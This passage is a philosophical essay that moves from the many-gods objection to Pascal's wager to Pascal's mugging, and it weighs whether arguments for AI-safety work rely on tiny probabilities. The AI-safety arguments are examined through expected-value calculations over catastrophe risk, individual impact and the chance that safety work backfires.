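The example works partly because a teacher is responsible for the whole class, whereas a stranger who gives a chocolate bar to one passer-by does no wrong to the next. A god who created everyone seems more like the teacher. Quinn's defender could say instead that belief, unlike red hair, is relevant to the gift. If salvation is a relationship with God, a person has to accept it, and she can't knowingly accept a relationship with someone she doesn't think exists. That explains why Clara can't enter the relationship today, but not why God would withdraw the offer when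 she dies, since she might gladly accept it once she knew it was real.

### Would the chances ever be equal?

Amanda Askell, in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), accepts that we should disbelieve if disbelief gave us the best chance of heaven, but she suspects that it doesn't. She counts divine hiddenness (God, if he exists, has not made his existence obvious) and our capacity to proportion belief to evidence as considerations in favor of a god who shuns believers. But she expects our capacity to calculate expected utilities and all the historical testimony for gods who want belief to outweigh them. She also finds it very unlikely that belief and non-belief would offer exactly the same chance of heaven, and asks what evidence could support that symmetry.

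Duncan claims only that we can't tell which chance is greater, not that they are equal. Whether this is enough depends on how precise credences have to be. If Clara must have an exact number for each god, a tie would be a remarkable coincidence, and the slightest difference would settle what she should do. But suppose the most she can say is that each credence lies between 0.00001 and 0.00003. Then *pc* − *ps* could be anything from −0.00002 to 0.00002. With *H* at a trillion, Christianity could be anywhere from twenty million units behind to twenty million ahead, so she can't use the calculation to decide.

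A range seems a more honest description of anyone's opinion about these gods than a single figure. But it leaves both choices open rather than favoring atheism, so Clara has to decide on other grounds.

Askell's appeal to testimony also groups together all the gods who want belief, although a person usually has to choose one to follow. Duncan considers a god who saves every theist, but notes that scriptures typically describe a god who favors believers in those particular scriptures. Scriptures therefore give little support to a god who saves every theist.

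Jackson weighs the chance that some traditional religion is true against the chance that atheists are saved and theists are not. This comparison leaves out the professor's God, who does not object to sincere theists but still offers Clara a chance of heaven that he denies to Ben. Testimony that God rewards faith also leaves open whether he rewards faith acquired for the sake of the reward.

Askell says that anyone who raises the atheist-loving god is "already on my side", because the only remaining dispute is about what God wants. Mackie could answer that he was borrowing Pascal's premises to show that they don't lead to Pascal's conclusion. But Askell's remark does apply to an unbeliever who seriously relies on the professor's God. If she thought him the more probable god, she would have a reason to protect her unbelief however she could, even by refusing to read good arguments for theism.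 She would then be a mercenary manipulator herself, and the professor's God would have no more reason to reward her than to reward Ben.

### Motives and methods

Mackie accuses the wagerer of having a mercenary motive and of manipulating his own understanding. Most theists who reply focus on the motive. Schlesinger argued that the pleasure of salvation is so exalted that wanting it is a "noble greed", and that if God exists, no reasoning that leads us to believe in him can be bad. Saka answers that this depends on what God values, since God might reward only people whose true beliefs rest on good evidence.

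Terence Penelhum, whom Feezell quotes, points out that Pascal never mistook self-interest for faith and recommended religious practice only as a way to prepare to receive it. Feezell compares this to Aristotle's view that a person becomes just by performing just actions and may come to value justice for its own sake. Jackson also says motives can improve over time, and that someone might wager from the start because she wants to know a good God.

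These are reasonable answers to the charge of mercenary motives. But a woman who trains herself to ignore her doubts because she longs to know God has still tampered with her judgment. Feezell adds that even if the wagerer ends up with real faith, we have no reason to think that a just God would punish the honest doubter.

Askell treats the question as one more probability to estimate. Suppose there are only two possible gods, equally likely to exist, and both require belief. One might reward belief adopted for gain, and the other never would. You should then wager on the first. If the second became sufficiently more probable, Askell says, perhaps you should try to instill in yourself and others a belief not adopted for gain. This reply works for gods who require belief, but the professor's God doesn't require it.

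Pasternack tries to exclude gods who forbid wagering. He argues that a sincere wagerer is trying to serve her own interests, and that she would break such a god's rule by choosing him, so she can't choose him without giving up wagering. He may be right that she can't win this god's reward by betting on him. But Clara, who follows the evidence instead of betting, is saved if he exists, while Ben is not. The god therefore still affects how their choices compare, even if no wagerer can choose him.

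The argument also has less force against the professor's God than against a god who forbids all wagering. Mackie's god objects to people who manipulate their own understandings. Someone could do Pascal's calculation, decide the stakes are high, and therefore investigate religion as honestly as she can. Her motive might be partly mercenary, but she hasn't corrupted her judgment, and a god who cares about honest inquiry might well accept her.

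We can compare this policy with Ben's using figures from Pruss's example of a churchgoer who attends Mass to look for evidence. Let *c* be her credence in a god who saves Christians however they came to believe, and *r* her credence in a professor's God who saves every honest inquirer. If she manipulates herself and the method always works, her chance of heaven is *c*. Suppose instead that she searches honestly. If the Christian-favoring god exists, she has a 0.2 chance of coming to believe, and if the professor's God exists, she is certain to be saved. Her chance of heaven is then 0.2*c* + *r*, which is greater than *c* whenever *r* is more than 0.8*c*.

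So the professor's God can be somewhat less probable than the Christian-favoring god and still make honest inquiry the better bet. If *c* is 0.00002, *r* only has to exceed 0.000016. For someone with almost no prospect of finding persuasive evidence, *r* would have to be nearly as large as *c*. But anyone who considers the two gods equally likely does better to keep thinking critically while going to Mass.

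## Pascal's mugging and the case for working on AI risk

Many of the wager's difficulties come from its infinite prize. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that keeps the tiny probability but makes the reward huge and finite, so ordinary arithmetic works again. Critics of work on AI risk often compare it to the mugging because they think the case for it relies on tiny chances of affecting enormous stakes.

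### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

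But such a number takes only a few symbols to write. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. An extra arrow barely lengthens the stranger's threat but raises the stakes enormously, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, worried that an AI that reasoned this way would act on the calculation, even though a person would dismiss the threat. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

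The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), published in the journal *Analysis*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will repay many times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal says this is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

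The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the money.

- Hand over the wallet: (1,000 quadrillion × 1/10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 Utils
- Keep the wallet: 0 Utils

Pascal says critiques of the wager have made him doubt whether infinite values exist. The mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet.

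When rewards are finite, we can compare two offers without Schlesinger's principle. But unlike Pascal's God, the mugger can ask for his victim's credence first and then name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Pascal could have escaped by sticking to his earlier answer that bigger promises are less believable. If his credence fell tenfold whenever the promised reward rose tenfold, the mugger would gain nothing by raising his offer. Pascal gives up this defense when he names a single credence for every possible promise. Yudkowsky's version is harder to escape because probabilities based on description length don't fall as fast as the promised rewards can grow.

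### Would an opposite possibility cancel the offer?

Yudkowsky thought rival gods were an easy answer to the original wager, because infinite utilities "are all the same size" and so cancel out. His examples included a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. This god is more like Duncan's skeptic-favoring god than a god who rewards honest inquiry.

Some of his readers gave the same reply to the mugging. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably cause vast suffering in some other reality, yet nobody avoids typing it, because it could just as easily prevent the suffering. Another answered that the mugger is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than by chance. A third doubted that this applies to someone with such an obvious motive to lie.

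Bostrom's figures show how much depends on this. Suppose Pascal imagines a second being who will give 1,000 quadrillion happy days to anyone who refuses the mugger. The table shows Pascal's expected gain from handing over his wallet rather than keeping it.

| Probability of the second being, compared with the mugger's promise | Expected gain from handing over the wallet |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | −11 Utils |
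| Equal | −1 Util |
| 1% lower | 0 Utils |
| 10% lower | 9 Utils |

The vast rewards cancel only in the second row, where Pascal loses just the value of his wallet. If the second being is even 2% less probable than the mugger's promise, Pascal should pay. If both rewards were a million times larger, a difference in probability of more than one part in 100 million would be enough. As with Duncan's two gods, the more probable reward determines the choice unless the two probabilities are almost equal.

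Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, applies this to the survival of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is preparing a plague, and that the brewery's vaccine laboratory will lose its electricity unless someone buys him a pint. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the story about the pint one in a million. Together these give one chance in a quadrillion of saving ten quadrillion future lives, or ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life. If a life lasts 20,000 days, a tenth is 2,000 days (the mugger says 200), so he buys the pint.

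The mugger then warns Pascal's descendant that every choice he makes has some chance of destroying humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant invents an opposite story, in which the other shop's bright orange packaging makes a future leader more impulsive, and proposes treating the two risks as equal. The mugger answers that both stories can be possible without being equally likely, and that "the smallest difference in probability" is enough to favor one shop.

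That answer works against someone with an exact credence in each story. Someone with only a range of credences, as Clara had for her two gods, can reasonably choose the shop with better groceries. But they can't dismiss every large stake this way, because sometimes the evidence favors one direction.

### The charge against AI-risk work

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen compares predictions of AI doom to the pitch of a stranded alien who needs $20 to repair his ship and promises utopia in return. He is answering doomsayers who think that AI will bring armageddon and that any work on AI hastens it. Cohen calls this "rank speculation" and makes the many-gods reply that the opposite claims are "just as plausible": AI might bring utopia, in which case we should hurry, or safety research might delay armageddon by centuries. He approves of researchers who build AI with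 a strong focus on safety.

The writer Cory Doctorow heard a similar argument when he shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow wrote on his blog, Pluralistic (2026), that this struck him as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager".

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan accepts the usual objections to Pascal and adds a "God of Atheism", who hides to test his creatures' skepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him. Brennan also rejects the argument that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving a future with septillions of beings should take priority over everything else. At such odds, we would also have to consider whether human extinction might be good because it would let blissful, virtuous crabs evolve. Such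 speculative estimates are also subject to the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best is probably one we have overvalued, and the problem gets worse as the estimates become less certain.

But Brennan denies that people who work on AI safety reason like this. When Brennan asked them how likely human extinction was within ten years, they said 10%, 20%, 50% or sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the share of people with red hair. People reason about chances of that size all the time.

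In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) had already complained about people who hear of a large payoff and assume that its probability must be tiny. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The same mistake is possible with AI, but avoiding it doesn't settle the dispute, because three different probabilities are involved:

- the probability that AI causes a catastrophe
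- the probability that a particular person's work changes the outcome
- the probability that the future would otherwise contain vast numbers of people

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Several people who build AI give high estimates of the danger. In September 2026, Fortune quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, but worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

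These figures are personal judgments, and Brennan points out a selection effect, because people who conclude that AI will soon kill everyone get jobs trying to stop it, while others do something else. But even if Hubinger's figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would be one in 1,000, which is far higher than the mugger's odds. Anyone who calls the danger itself Pascalian has to argue that the experts are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

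In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both positions unreasonable.

### How likely is one person to make a difference?

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can do much about it. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

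So the relevant probability is that of your own effort averting a catastrophe. Thornley thinks it is high enough because his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is weak evidence, since the people in a chain of acquaintances may not pass the message on.

Robert Wiblin's *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015) gives a hypothetical calculation that assumes a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that harder, earlier work can make it safe. If a team of five improves the odds of solving the problem by a hundredth of that 30%, it has a 0.03% chance of changing the outcome. Each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. Wiblin thought the team's contribution plausible because five people would have increased the world's effort by 20%. The field has grown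 enormously since then, so one more researcher probably makes a smaller difference today.

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend giving priority to the long-term future, give the example of wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive. Other philosophers have proposed thresholds below which we should ignore a probability. The philosopher David Thorstad lists several in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. Condorcet's was around one in 100,000, Borel's was one in a million, and Bradley Monton's, a recent proposal, is about one in two quadrillion.

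### Lives now and lives in the far future

The case for AI safety can rest entirely on people who are alive today. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the spending would save at least 80,000 lives in expectation, at no more than $12,500 each.

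That would be a bargain for a government that spends millions of dollars to prevent one road death. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 by buying malaria nets should still buy the nets, unless she also cares about future generations. Like other cost-benefit arguments, this one can fail if the benefits are too small for the cost.

Suppose one person's career accounts for 1% of that billion, and her influence is proportional. She has one chance in 10 million of averting the catastrophe, or an expected 800 lives saved. By Borel's threshold, she should ignore that chance. But so should each of the hundred people in the program, even though their combined chance is well above the threshold. A threshold that depends on how the work is divided seems a poor reason for all of them not to do the work.

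A calculation by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which Thorstad also quotes, is much closer to the mugging. It uses a 0.01% chance that an estimate is right that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, so the expected number is 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same reduction is worth less than a second of one person's life. Almost all the value comes from the far future, so the conclusion depends on the 0.01%. If the right figure were one in 10⁵⁰, the benefit would fall to a billionth of a billionth of one life.

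A commenter replying to Brennan thinks this is what critics have in mind when they call AI safety a Pascal's wager. The remote possibility is a future with septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes that future less likely. The commenter is right, but a single danger makes little difference. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and is safe afterwards, it still has a 90% chance of a long future. If the risk stays at 10% every century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 38,000.

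The largest estimates therefore rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad says versions strong enough to support these estimates require risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay that low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Chappell had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad objects that anyone can name a scenario with high stakes, just as anyone can name a god. His example is a "time of carols", in which people spend the future tied up and listening to Christmas carols. Naming a scenario is not evidence for it, so he wants arguments for the 1% figure.

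Chappell replied in the comments that he had already made an exception for opposite possibilities that cancel out, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that they are less credible because people don't want to die and so will probably keep trying to reduce the risk of extinction, while hardly anyone will want endless carols. That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it gives much less support to a 10,000-fold improvement that lasts for a million years.

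### When safety work backfires

The closest counterpart to a rival god is the possibility that safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that the mugger in the coin story either helps or does nothing. Most people in AI safety, by contrast, seem to think that some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing doom as well as the chance of averting it.

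The blogger segyges argues in *Against Doom and Pause AI* that campaigns to pause AI add noise and can make it harder to pursue better measures, such as safety evaluations and interpretability research (the study of how AI systems work internally). Cohen's doomsayers hold nearly the opposite view, that any work on AI brings armageddon closer.

We can add this to the earlier calculation. Let *a* be the chance that $1 billion of safety spending averts a catastrophe, and *b* the chance that it causes one. The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × (*a* − *b*), which has the same form as Duncan's comparison of two gods. With *a* at 1 in 100,000, the expected number of lives saved depends on *b* as follows.

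| *b*, the chance of causing a catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.5 in 100,000 | 40,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.9 in 100,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | −8,000 | none saved |

When we count only people alive today, a chance of backfire weakens the case even if it is smaller than the chance of success. If that chance is 0.9 in 100,000, the money still does some good, but the donor has even more reason to buy malaria nets. With 10⁴⁸ future lives at stake, the same 10% advantage would outweigh every other use of the money, so the argument depends on getting the sign of *a* − *b* right.

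Cohen's claim that opposite scenarios are just as plausible needs separate support for each kind of work, because testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release could backfire in different ways from campaigning to halt all AI research. People can study those risks. A donor can also avoid the projects whose critics have the best arguments, or pay for research into which projects help. But if all she can say about a project is that *a* and *b* each lie between 0.5 and 1.5 in 100,000, the expected effect of her billion dollars could be anywhere from 80,000 lives saved to 80,000 lives lost. Even if she has a high estimate of the danger from AI, she won't know whether the project does more good than harm.
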